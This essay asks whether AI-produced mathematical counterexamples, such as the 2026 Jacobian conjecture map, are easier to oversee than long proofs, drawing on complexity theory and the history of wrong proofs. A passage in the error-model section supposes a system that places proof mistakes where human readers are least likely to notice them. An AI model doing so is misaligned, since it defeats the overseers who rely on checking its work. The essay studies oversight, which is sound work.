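# Why counterexamples from AI systems are easier to oversee than proofs

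## What it takes to check a counterexample and a proof

A universal claim is a statement that every object of some kind has some property. Mathematicians can settle such a claim with a proof or a counterexample. A proof shows that the property holds in every case, through a chain of logical steps, each following from earlier ones. A counterexample is an object that meets the claim's conditions but lacks the property, and a single one makes the claim false. For example, take the claim that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n, starting from 0. This holds for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone who can multiply can confirm this without knowing how somebody found the number 40.

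The number 40 is a witness, a specific object offered to show that something exists, in this case an exception. A long proof usually gives its reader no such object to test. The reader has to check every step, because one false step can leave the conclusion unproved.

AI systems now produce both counterexamples and proofs on questions that mathematicians could not settle for decades. The overseer is the person or system that decides whether to accept such output. Scalable oversight means methods for judging AI work that is too hard or too plentiful for people to judge unaided. Counterexamples are attractive for this purpose because one that is hard to find can still be easy to check.

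Software does much of the testing. A computer algebra system manipulates formulas exactly, expanding products and taking derivatives as a person would on paper. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Either can serve as the checker, meaning the procedure or program that does the test.

### Four senses of "easier"

"Easier to oversee" can mean that the check takes less time or requires less expertise from the overseer. It can also mean that the check has a smaller trusted base. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a successful check to show what it seems to show, including the software, the theorems that the argument borrows, and the translation of the claim into symbols. Finally, it can mean a lower chance of false acceptance, which is approving a wrong claim or argument.

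An overseer can gain in one of these respects and lose in another. A referee who skims a proof saves time but lets more errors through. A computer algebra system spares its user hours of expansion, but its code becomes part of the trusted base. An overseer who uses a proof assistant doesn't have to follow the argument but has to trust the software. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper on verifying Lean's own checking program, reports that an earlier proof of Lean's soundness (the guarantee that its rules cannot prove a falsehood) no longer directly applies because of new features in Lean. The paper treats mistakes in both theory and code as routine, and recommends testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification to catch them. Checking inside the software also cannot settle statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement that passed the check means the same as the original claim.

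### The Jacobian conjecture

A famous problem that was settled in July 2026 is small enough to work through completely. It concerns polynomial maps. A polynomial map takes the coordinates of a point and computes the coordinates of a new point from them, using only addition and multiplication. The map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, measures how the map stretches space around a given point. As the mathematician Melissa Lee explained in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space around any point. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, was that every polynomial map with such a determinant can be undone by another polynomial map.

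The Jacobian conjecture is true for polynomials in one variable, and *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (Pissolato, 2026) proves this in a few lines. If the derivative of a polynomial is a non-zero constant a, the polynomial must be ax + b, which has the inverse (x − b)/a. A reader who knows school calculus can check this proof in a minute, so not all proofs are hard to oversee.

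With more variables, nobody found anything like it, and a series of claimed proofs failed because of subtle errors. A proof for all dimensions would have had to cover every polynomial map in any number of variables. Eva Roytburg of *Fortune* reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026) that a great proof can run to hundreds of pages and take months of explaining before experts trust it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told her that language models tend to fill gaps in long arguments with plausible-sounding filler. An overseer checking for such gaps therefore needs to read every page.

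### The map and the two calculations

On 19 July 2026, during the World Cup final, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture was false. The post, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces, thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for asking about the problem and "my other close friend fable", meaning Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, for working on it. By the count in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the counterexample was 216 characters long. It is a map that sends the point (x, y, z) to the point (P, Q, R), where

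P = (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, the map must satisfy its condition (the determinant is a nonzero constant) but fail its conclusion (some polynomial map undoes it). Both can be checked by calculation.

The determinant comes from nine derivatives, which record how each of P, Q and R changes with each of x, y and z. They look simpler with two abbreviations, u = 1 + xy and w = x²z:

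| | with x | with y | with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3u²yz + (6u+1)y³ | 3u²xz + (12u²−3u−1)y | u³ |
| Q | (9u²−6u)z + (18u−6)y² | 6uw + 27u² − 30u + 4 | 3u²x |
| R | 8 − 6u − 3w | −3x² | −x³ |

The determinant is a sum of three parts, one for each entry in the last column. Each part multiplies that entry by a cross-difference of the four entries outside its row and column, and the middle part takes a minus sign. Whenever the expansion multiplies entries together, the stray powers of x, y and z combine into xy, which is u − 1, or into x²z, which is w. For example, u³ times (9u²−6u)z times −3x² is −3u³(9u²−6u)w. The whole determinant therefore becomes a polynomial in u and w, and only eleven terms ever appear in it. These are their coefficients:

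| Term | Part from u³ | Part from 3u²x | Part from −x³ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u⁴w² | 18 | −27 | 9 | 0 |
| u⁵w | 90 | −135 | 45 | 0 |
| u⁴w | −120 | 180 | −60 | 0 |
| u³w | 12 | −18 | 6 | 0 |
| u²w | 0 | −9 | 9 | 0 |
| u⁶ | 108 | −162 | 54 | 0 |
| u⁵ | −270 | 405 | −135 | 0 |
| u⁴ | 174 | −261 | 87 | 0 |
| u³ | −14 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| u² | 0 | 15 | −15 | 0 |
| constant | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

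Everything cancels except −2. This result is a universal claim, since it covers infinitely many points (x, y, z), and the calculation is its proof. The proof is easy to check because algebra reduces the infinitely many cases to eleven sums, and no step calls for judgement.

For the second half, Alpöge supplied three points that the map sends to the same place: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second of them xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy = −1/2 and 4 + 3xy = −1/2 as well. Then

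P = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Q = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y is zero, so P = z = −1/4 and Q = R = 0. Going from (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1, 3/2, 13/2) reverses the signs of x and y. This leaves P unchanged and reverses the signs of Q and R, which were both zero, so the map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) to three different points.

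A map like this is a directly checkable counterexample, meaning a finite object for which a routine calculation can confirm both that it meets the conjecture's conditions and that the conjecture fails for it. The three points make the failure much easier to check because they act as a certificate, which is extra data supplied with an answer that lets a simple procedure confirm it. An expert could still have seen the failure without them. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, points out in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that R factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), while no component of an invertible polynomial map can factor in this way. That argument is also short, but the overseer has to know the fact about components, which then becomes part of the trusted base. An explicit object is a theorem-dependent counterexample when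 its required properties can be confirmed only with the help of further theorems.

An infinite counterexample is an infinite object or an endless family, described by a rule. Somebody has to prove its properties, because no calculation can check every case. One appeared within a day. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that on 20 July a mathematician named Gallagher gave a construction that yields a map for every whole number d from 3 upwards, and that each map typically sends d points to one. Anyone can check the map for d = 7 as above, but it took a proof to show that every map in the family works.

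### How others confirmed it

Buzzard told Roytburg that by the time he woke up in London the next morning, someone had already checked the result in Lean. Other people used computer algebra. *Jacobian conjecture counterexample by LLM*, Antonov's post on Wolfram's user forum, describes running the symbolic computations in two separate algebra programs and comparing the answers. Pissolato notes that direct computation gives −2. Lee said these checks were fast because the formula is short.

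The most explicit record is an entry in an archive of Isabelle proofs. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) date it to 20 July in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and note that stable Lean and other verification files appeared the same day. Their file writes P, Q and R as symbolic expressions, defines differentiation for such expressions, and proves that the definition agrees with ordinary derivatives of complex functions. From there Isabelle derives the nine entries of the table of derivatives, the determinant's value of −2, the three-way collision and the absence of any polynomial inverse, so the determinant is not taken from a computer algebra system. The proof about derivatives supports statement fidelity, because without it a sceptic could doubt that the file's "Jacobian" was the real one. A reader still has to check that the definition of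 "polynomially invertible", which is a few lines long, matches Keller's question.

Ramos and colleagues used AI help to write the proof, but Isabelle checked the final definitions, statements and proofs, so the evidence doesn't rely on the AI's claims.

The same file also shows how much a general claim can lengthen a formal proof. A counterexample in three variables gives one in any larger number of variables, because the map can leave the extra coordinates unchanged. This takes one sentence on paper, but in the Isabelle text the general argument, which has to hold for any number of added variables, is at least as long as the map, its determinant and its three points together.

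By all four measures, this result was easy to oversee. It took hours to confirm. The check uses derivatives of polynomials and a three-by-three determinant, which students learn early at university, and requires no knowledge of the large literature on the conjecture. Someone checking by hand has to trust arithmetic and the definition of the determinant, while someone using Isabelle has to trust its core and about a page of definitions. A false result would be accepted only if hand calculation, unrelated algebra programs and two proof assistants all gave the same wrong answer, which is very unlikely. However, we can't estimate an error rate for counterexamples in general from a single case, and this one is close to the most favourable kind.

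### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation does not show why such a map should exist. "One can check out that it's correct," Mathew told Roytburg, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Smithsonian Magazine quotes blunter remarks from Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University. He said that people want to learn something from an answer, and that the problem mattered because mathematicians expected its solution to teach them more than a yes or no.

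Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, afterwards tried to explain the example in a post on 21 July, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026). He accepts the check, which he calls "extremely quick", and then describes the formula as a "massive miracle". A map of degree seven in three variables could have a determinant of degree 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients would have to vanish. A generic polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Writing the determinant in u and w removes some of the surprise by reducing the number of cancellations to ten, but it does not explain why those ten occur.

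Tao's explanation, which he posted on his blog What's new after others had posted a geometric account, starts by multiplying a linear polynomial, L = as + bt, by a quadratic one, M, to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, any of which could be L, so this map sends three inputs to one output. Tao then requires the resultant of L and M, a number that is zero exactly when they share a root, to equal 1. This keeps the root of L separate from the roots of M, so one can still tell which factor was L after any small change, and the map is reversible close to each point. Fixing one coefficient of the cubic at 1 reduces the number of dimensions to three.

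Tao's description explains why Alpöge's three points have the same image. In his coordinates, that image, (−1/4, 0, 0), represents the cubic s²t − t³/4, which equals t(s − t/2)(s + t/2), and each of the three points corresponds to choosing a different factor as L. The pairs (L, M) that meet Tao's conditions form a curved set inside five-dimensional space, and a polynomial change of variables turns this set into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves this in coordinates but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it, and he didn't need one to accept the counterexample.

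David Speyer gave another account on 23 July, and Gao builds on it. Speyer starts with the tangent lines of a curve in the plane. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, and for other curves the number can be higher. So a map that takes a point on the curve and a distance along the tangent there, and returns the point reached, must send several inputs to one output. Its determinant is not constant, but changes of variable built from products and quotients of the coordinates cancel the factor that varies. The points where different inputs would have merged then move to infinity, which the conjecture's condition allows. Gao uses this explanation, which the formula alone does not provide, to construct new examples in four and five dimensions.

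Checking the map does not show how Claude Fable found it, and Lee wrote in July that neither Alpöge's prompts nor the model's output was public. Van den Essen also found it "not at all clear" how the model got there, and spent part of the summer working out how a person might have done so. Van den Essen fixes the third component as x + x²y + x³z, assumes that the other two contain z only to the first power, and makes the unwanted parts of the determinant vanish one after another, taking the simplest choice at each stage. This leaves a polynomial in one quantity, of degree at most six. Requiring that polynomial to be constant determines the last unknown and gives a determinant of −1/9, and the resulting map is Alpöge's after a rescaling of the coordinates. The route is elementary, but van den Essen planned it while looking at the answer, and reports assuming at first that a related extension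 was too much to hope for. The derivation is evidence that a person could have found the map, but not of how the model found it. The result is true either way, but an overseer would have learned almost nothing from the check about whether the model's method could be relied on for the next problem.

The two-variable conjecture also remains open. Adding coordinates extends the counterexample to higher dimensions but not to lower ones, and Ramos and colleagues state that their proof does not cover the two-variable case. Gao cites an earlier result that the conjecture holds for all two-variable maps of degree up to 100, so any counterexample must have a higher degree than Alpöge's. Two polynomials and a pair of points with the same image would be enough to disprove the conjecture. Proving it would require an argument that covers every pair of polynomials, which someone else would then have to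 check.

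## What logic and complexity theory say about the difference

### From "for all" to "there exists"

A universal claim has the logical form "for every x, if x meets the conditions, then x has the property". Its negation is "there exists an x that meets the conditions and lacks the property", so one such x is enough to refute the claim.

The difference therefore comes from the form of the claim, not from disproof as such. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A list of 300 names proves that such a group exists, and checking it means looking up 44,850 pairs. Here the disproof is harder to check than the proof, because it has to rule out every possible group of 300.

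The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much a single object could have settled. In 1984 the mathematician Guy Robin proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to the following inequality holding for every whole number n above 5,040:

σ(n) < eᵞ × n × ln(ln n)

Here σ(n) is the sum of all the divisors of n, and eᵞ is a constant, about 1.781. The inequality fails at n = 5,040, where σ(n) is 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237. It holds at n = 10,080, where σ(n) is 39,312 and the right-hand side is about 39,878. One failure above 5,040 would have refuted the Riemann hypothesis. An overseer who had the prime factors of n could have confirmed the failure by calculating σ(n) with a short formula and comparing it with a sufficiently precise value of the right-hand side. No such number exists, because the hypothesis is true. *The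 stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted proof of November 2026 ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean.

A counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture only if a calculation can establish that it has the required properties. The twin prime conjecture is that for every number N there is a pair of primes above N that differ by 2. A counterexample would be an N with no such pair above it. N might be short to write down, but an overseer would still need a proof that no such pair exists among the infinitely many numbers above it.

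The Jacobian conjecture has a similar structure: for every map with a non-zero constant determinant, there exists a polynomial inverse. Showing that a map is a counterexample therefore means proving another "for all" claim, that every polynomial candidate fails to be its inverse. Alpöge's three points rule out every candidate at once, so the candidates don't have to be checked separately.

### Three classes of counterexample

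Counterexamples differ in how much of the argument a calculation can cover:

| Class | What the check involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly checkable | A routine calculation on a finite object | The Jacobian map with its three points |
| Theorem-dependent | A calculation, plus theorems that connect its result to the claim | A number violating Robin's inequality, had one existed, as a refutation of the Riemann hypothesis |
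| Infinite | A proof about an infinite object or every member of an endless family | Point configurations that refute Erdős's unit-distance conjecture |

Some claims cannot be refuted by a finite counterexample. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among n points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. No single arrangement of points can contradict this, because it is a claim about growth. *Counterexample Machines*, by the commentator joseluischavezcalva, describes how an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 with configurations in which the number of pairs grows like n to a power greater than one. An overseer has to check a proof that the construction works for arbitrarily large n, and that proof can contain the same sorts of error as any other.

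### Disproofs that supply no object

A disproof can also show that a counterexample exists without producing one. The best-known case concerns the Mertens function, M(x). To calculate it, take the whole numbers up to x that are not divisible by any square above 1, then add 1 for each that has an even number of prime factors and subtract 1 for each that has an odd number. In 1897 Franz Mertens published a 50-page table of values up to 10,000 and concluded that M(x) very probably stays between −√x and √x for every x above 1.

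Robert von Sterneck computed M(n) for n up to five million and conjectured a tighter limit of half √x for every x above 200. Odlyzko and te Riele report in *Disproof of the Mertens conjecture* that Wolfgang Jurkat disproved this in 1960 with very little computation but gave no specific exception, and that later searches found some. The smallest n above 200 at which M(n) exceeds the upper limit is 7,725,038,629, where M(n) is 43,947 and half the square root of n is about 43,946.1. Checking this directly is routine but requires adding more than seven billion terms, so a directly checkable counterexample can still take far too much arithmetic for a person with pencil and paper.

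Odlyzko and te Riele disproved Mertens' own conjecture in a journal paper published in 1985. Their method treats M(x)/√x as a sum of infinitely many waves, whose frequencies come from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the points where it equals zero). If enough waves peak together, the sum exceeds 1. Odlyzko and te Riele computed 2,000 zeros to about 100 digits and used a new algorithm to find a place where many of the waves nearly line up. A smoothed, finite version of the sum is above 1.06 there. The smoothed value is a weighted average, so M(x)/√x must also get that high somewhere, and a theorem based on work by Albert Ingham shows that it does so again and again. The argument does not identify any specific x where this happens.

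Nobody had found an explicit value of x by November 2025, when *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) referred to the "current futility" of trying to locate the first one. Computations had covered every x up to 10¹⁶, and |M(x)| never exceeded 0.571√x except at x = 1.

Researchers can, however, put an upper limit on how far one would have to search. In 1987 János Pintz proved a theorem that turns the disproof into a numerical test. The overseer takes a given number y and evaluates a finite sum over the zeros up to a certain height. If the sum's absolute value exceeds 1 by at least a tiny margin, a counterexample exists below exp(y + √y). In *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, Kim and Nguyen (2025) found a y that puts the first counterexample below exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), using barely half a day on one processor core. The previous best bound was exp(1.017 × 10²⁹).

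Their y is a short, checkable witness that the sum is large. Pintz's theorem then implies that a counterexample exists, so the theorem becomes part of the trusted base. The counterexample would be of little use to an overseer if it were near the new bound, which has about 8.5 billion billion digits. Calculating M(x) at just x = 10²⁵, which has 26 digits, recently took 34.6 days.

### Satisfiability, NP and coNP

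The Mertens case shows that a finite check can still be too long to carry out in practice. Complexity theory studies how the work a computation needs grows with the size of its input, so it can distinguish checks that stay short from those that do not.

The standard example is satisfiability. A Boolean formula combines variables, each either true or false, with "and", "or" and "not". The question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Consider

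(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b)

Setting both variables to true satisfies this formula, and anyone can confirm it by substitution. If we add a fourth part, (not a or not b), none of the four possible assignments works. Listing four failures is easy, but a formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. A certificate is short if its length is at most some fixed power of the question's length. coNP is the corresponding class for "no". Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment is a short certificate. Nobody knows a type of certificate that is short and quick to check for every unsatisfiable formula, although solvers can produce manageable ones for many practical formulas. If every unsatisfiable formula had such a certificate, NP and coNP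 would be the same class, because every NP question can be translated into one about satisfiability.

Most researchers expect the classes to differ, but proving it would also prove P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. If P equaled NP, there would be a fast algorithm for satisfiability, and the record of its run would serve as a certificate for a "no" answer as well as a "yes", so the classes would be the same. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, but it was still unproved in early December 2026. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, but Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof now feels "not far".

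Part of that optimism comes from proofs in November 2026 of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains Anthropic's proof, which concerns the permanent, a polynomial like the determinant but with no minus signs. The proof shows that no circuit built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with a number of operations that grows only as a power of the matrix size. This is a claim about every possible circuit, the same general kind of claim as P ≠ NP.

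The definition of "short" matters for another AI result from the autumn. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of formulas whose parts contain three variables each, in time that grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables. A count of zero shows that a formula is unsatisfiable, so for large enough formulas the record of a run is a much shorter certificate than a list of every assignment, though still not short in the sense that defines NP. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm, and Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold an input that large, so the result gives overseers no usable certificates.

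### Prime numbers as an exception

Some claims look universal but have short certificates. For example, "n is prime" means that no whole number between 1 and n divides n. Such a divisor would be an obvious certificate that n is composite. In 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that primality has short certificates too.

They rely on an older theorem, associated with Édouard Lucas, that n is prime if some number a passes two tests. First, dividing aⁿ⁻¹ by n must leave a remainder of 1. Second, for every prime q that divides n − 1, dividing a raised to the power (n − 1)/q by n must leave a remainder other than 1.

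For n = 41, the number a = 6 works. The prime factors of 40 are 2 and 5, so the exponents to test are 40, 20 and 8. Dividing 6^40, 6^20 and 6^8 by 41 leaves remainders of 1, 40 and 10. Because only the first of these is 1, the first 40 powers of 6 leave 40 different remainders, none of which shares a factor with 41. Those remainders must be the numbers from 1 to 40, so 41 is prime.

A full certificate also has to show that 2 and 5 are prime, which it does with smaller certificates of the same kind. Its length grows at most roughly with the square of the number of digits in n, and the powers can be computed quickly by repeated squaring. Finding a certificate can be much harder than checking it, because it requires factoring n − 1. Since 2002, when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a fast test for primality, an overseer has not strictly needed a certificate.

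The wording of a claim is not a reliable sign of how hard the claim is to check. Lucas's theorem converts the claim that a number is prime, which is about every possible divisor, into a claim about a single number, and mathematicians had to prove the theorem only once. No comparable theorem is known for unsatisfiable formulas.

### A formal proof is also a finite object

Perhaps the best objection to the distinction is that a universal claim with a formal proof also has a witness, namely the proof, which is a finite text that a proof assistant can check. "This statement has a formal proof of at most a million lines" is then a "there exists" claim, just like "this formula has a satisfying assignment". Aaronson calls the Lean files that accompany AI proofs "certificates". Fortnow uses the same fact in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) to observe that if P = NP,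 one could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

The objection is correct, and it leaves a smaller asymmetry than the contrast between "for all" and "there exists" suggests. Part of this asymmetry is logical. Take a claim that every whole number has some property that a computer can test. If the claim is false, a counterexample exists, and the calculation that confirms it proves the claim false. But if the claim is true, there may be no formal proof of it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to check, cannot prove some true claims of this kind.

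Counterexamples have a less clear-cut advantage in size. No general formula can limit the length of a claim's shortest proof or the size of its smallest counterexample. In practice, though, counterexamples are often far smaller than proofs. A person can check the 216 characters of the Jacobian map by hand, but needs a machine to check 17.4 million lines of Lean and must then trust that machine.

For both kinds of result, the formal statement must also match the intended claim, and longer definitions leave more room for a mismatch. Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result on satisfiability and found it correct, but for a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. The mismatch did not undermine the central result, but someone had to read and understand the definitions to establish that.

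### Whether checking is easier than finding

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that verification is not always easier than generation. People sometimes sum up the belief that P ≠ NP as "verification is easier than generation" and use it as a reason to expect that humans can oversee AI work they could not have produced. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP implies only that, among those problems, finding a solution can be harder than checking one.

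Wentworth uses programs that halt, or eventually stop running, as an example of verification being harder than generation. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. Wentworth thinks verification becomes hard when the verifier must handle any possible input, including one that an adversary designed to deceive it.

Several replies pointed out that the example leaves out the certificate. An overseer can ask for a program together with a proof that it halts, and reject the pair if the proof is too hard to follow. Similarly, recognising a number as the product of two large primes is hard from the number alone, but easy if the person who multiplied them also supplies the factors. One commenter added that checking cannot be harder than finding if we fix the question and allow any valid form of certificate. The checker could always ignore the certificate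 and run the search itself.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that Wentworth's example mattered for delegating work. He argued that someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches can ask for a taller pile. Wentworth answered that this would not help against an adversary looking for cases that pass the test and also fool the overseer.

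Christiano then turned to software security. It is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a flaw, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, if necessary by carrying out the attack. Christiano asked for an example of a flaw that was still hard to confirm after someone had pointed it out. Entries in a contest for deceptively harmful code did not qualify, since laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth thought the lack of examples was weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice such flaws if they existed. Wentworth also mentioned unreliable juries as a sign that people often cannot judge a valid criticism. Christiano replied that one could look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise.

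"This program has a flaw" is a "there exists" claim, while "this program has no flaws" is a universal one. Another participant in the exchange noted that an AI system that points out flaws one by one therefore never gives its users a reason to believe that none are left. Christiano's argument supports trusting a demonstrated flaw, and proposals for AI systems to debate each other in front of a judge rely on something similar. Wentworth's argument applies to the claim users would eventually want, that the program is safe. His argument mostly doesn't apply to counterexamples in mathematics, because an overseer can refuse any that come without a workable check, although this means rejecting some correct ones.

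### Errors in a long chain of steps

Most mathematical proofs are still informal texts that leave routine steps to the reader. As a simple model, suppose a proof has 500 steps and each is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. For a 20-step calculation with the same reliability per step, the chance is about 2%.

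The 0.999 is only an illustration, and real errors are not independent. An author who misunderstands a definition may misuse it throughout a proof. The average number of errors per proof in this model is 0.5 whether or not the errors are independent, so if every faulty proof had five errors, only 10% of proofs would be faulty. The share of faulty proofs could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the steps fail together or not at all, to 50%, if no proof has more than one error. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of this range.

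Related errors are more worrying when the readers' mistakes are related too. Two readers who each miss one error in ten will both miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but they could both miss one in ten if they share blind spots.

Authors can also repair many errors without changing the conclusion. If they could fix nine errors out of ten, the chance of a fatal error in the 500-step proof would drop to about 5%. An overseer who approved a proof with a repairable gap would have accepted a wrong argument for a true claim. Counterexamples are usually harder to repair. If the Jacobian map's determinant had still contained an x, the map would have been useless, but the failure would have been easy to see.

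The model also assumes that errors are accidental. A system that has learned to write convincing proofs may make its mistakes where readers are least likely to notice them, which is the kind of pressure that worried Wentworth. An overseer would then learn little about the steps that matter from an average error rate per step.

Readers can check a chain of reasoning from beginning to end, but they can also look for counterexamples to its individual claims. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician working on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem describes asking Claude Fable and ChatGPT to write an exposition of one area from classic papers. The mathematician gave the text to Logos, a group with a tool for writing Lean proofs. The next day, Logos reported that one of the claims was false and supplied an explicit counterexample.

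## The historical record of wrong proofs and wrong counterexamples

If mistakes are harder to find in long arguments than in short calculations, wrong proofs should go unnoticed for longer than wrong counterexamples. We can test this against well over a century of mistakes by human mathematicians.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is the result that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof in 1879. It starts from the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed that country, assumed that four colours were enough for the smaller map, and put the country back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free.

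Suppose instead that it has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order. Kempe followed the chain of red and green countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it leaves red free. If it does, the chain cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow along the chain that starts at the blue neighbour leaves blue free. This part is also correct. For a country with five neighbours, Kempe made two such swaps.

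Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that the two swaps can interfere with each other. Either one is safe alone, but the first can change the chain that the second depends on, so two countries with a common border end up the same colour. Heawood gave a map of 25 countries on which this happens, and anyone with coloured pencils can follow the swaps and see the clash. Mathematicians had accepted Kempe's proof for 11 years. Heawood's map refutes a step in that proof but not the theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a computer's help.

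Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880. He assumed that you can walk along the edges of any polyhedron with three edges at each corner, visiting every corner exactly once and returning to the start. Julius Petersen pointed out the gap in 1891, also 11 years later. Nobody knew the assumption was false until 1946, when William Tutte found a polyhedron with 46 corners that has no such walk.

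### Failed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture has generated "a large number of incorrect proofs" (Borisov and Gabber). Ludwig Kraus published the earliest known one, for two variables, in 1884, 55 years before Keller's paper. It went unnoticed in work on the conjecture until a database search for the German word for Jacobian determinants found it. *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture* (Rodríguez Díaz, 2026) reconstructs the argument and locates the mistake.

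Kraus took a map made of two polynomials, p and q, held p fixed and asked how x depends on q. If several points share the same p and q, then x has several possible values. Kraus wanted to show that these values never merge or change places as q varies, because then x would have just one value and the map would have an inverse. The constant determinant rules out merging and swapping where x stays finite, but x may go to infinity for some values of q. Kraus dealt with those by writing x as 1/sᵐ, so that infinity corresponds to s = 0, and then repeating the finite argument, but that argument uses the derivative of x at s = 0, which doesn't exist.

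Rodríguez Díaz thinks the behaviour at infinity is still the main obstacle for geometric approaches to the problem. The merging points in Speyer's explanation of the 2026 counterexample also go to infinity. The error went undetected for 142 years, mostly because hardly anyone was looking at the paper.

Keller's own paper of 1939 proved a special case, for maps whose inverse can be written with fractions of polynomials. The failed proofs of the 1950s and 1960s came from prominent mathematicians and had expert readers. Monash Lens names Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, whose arguments contained subtle errors. The bibliography in Bass, Connell and Wright (1982), *The Jacobian conjecture*, lists two papers and a book by Segre from 1956 to 1960, and a 1961 paper by Gröbner titled "On a theorem of B. Segre". According to Moh (2008), in *Comment on a Paper by Yucai Su On Jacobian Conjecture*,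 Segre published three wrong proofs, Claude Chevalley accepted a wrong proof as a reviewer in the 1950s, and Igor Shafarevich used the conjecture as an established fact. Reviewers count as overseers here, so Chevalley's review was a false acceptance by an expert.

Yitang Zhang, who became famous in 2013 for a theorem on gaps between prime numbers, had earlier spent almost seven years at Purdue University on a doctorate about the two-variable case of the Jacobian conjecture, with Moh as his adviser. Zhang's main theorem in *The Jacobian conjecture and the degree of field extension* shows that the number of inputs that typically share one output is at most the smaller of the two polynomials' degrees. Proving the conjecture would require showing that this number is always 1. 李 reports in *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*, a news article from July 2026, that Zhang's adviser had asked him to build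 on a lemma, or intermediate result, that later turned out to be false, which invalidated the work. 李 doesn't say which lemma it was or who found the mistake, so we can't tell how long it went unnoticed. 李 also connects the episode with Zhang's long difficulty in finding a job, which suggests that a wrong proof can harm the career of someone who relies on it.

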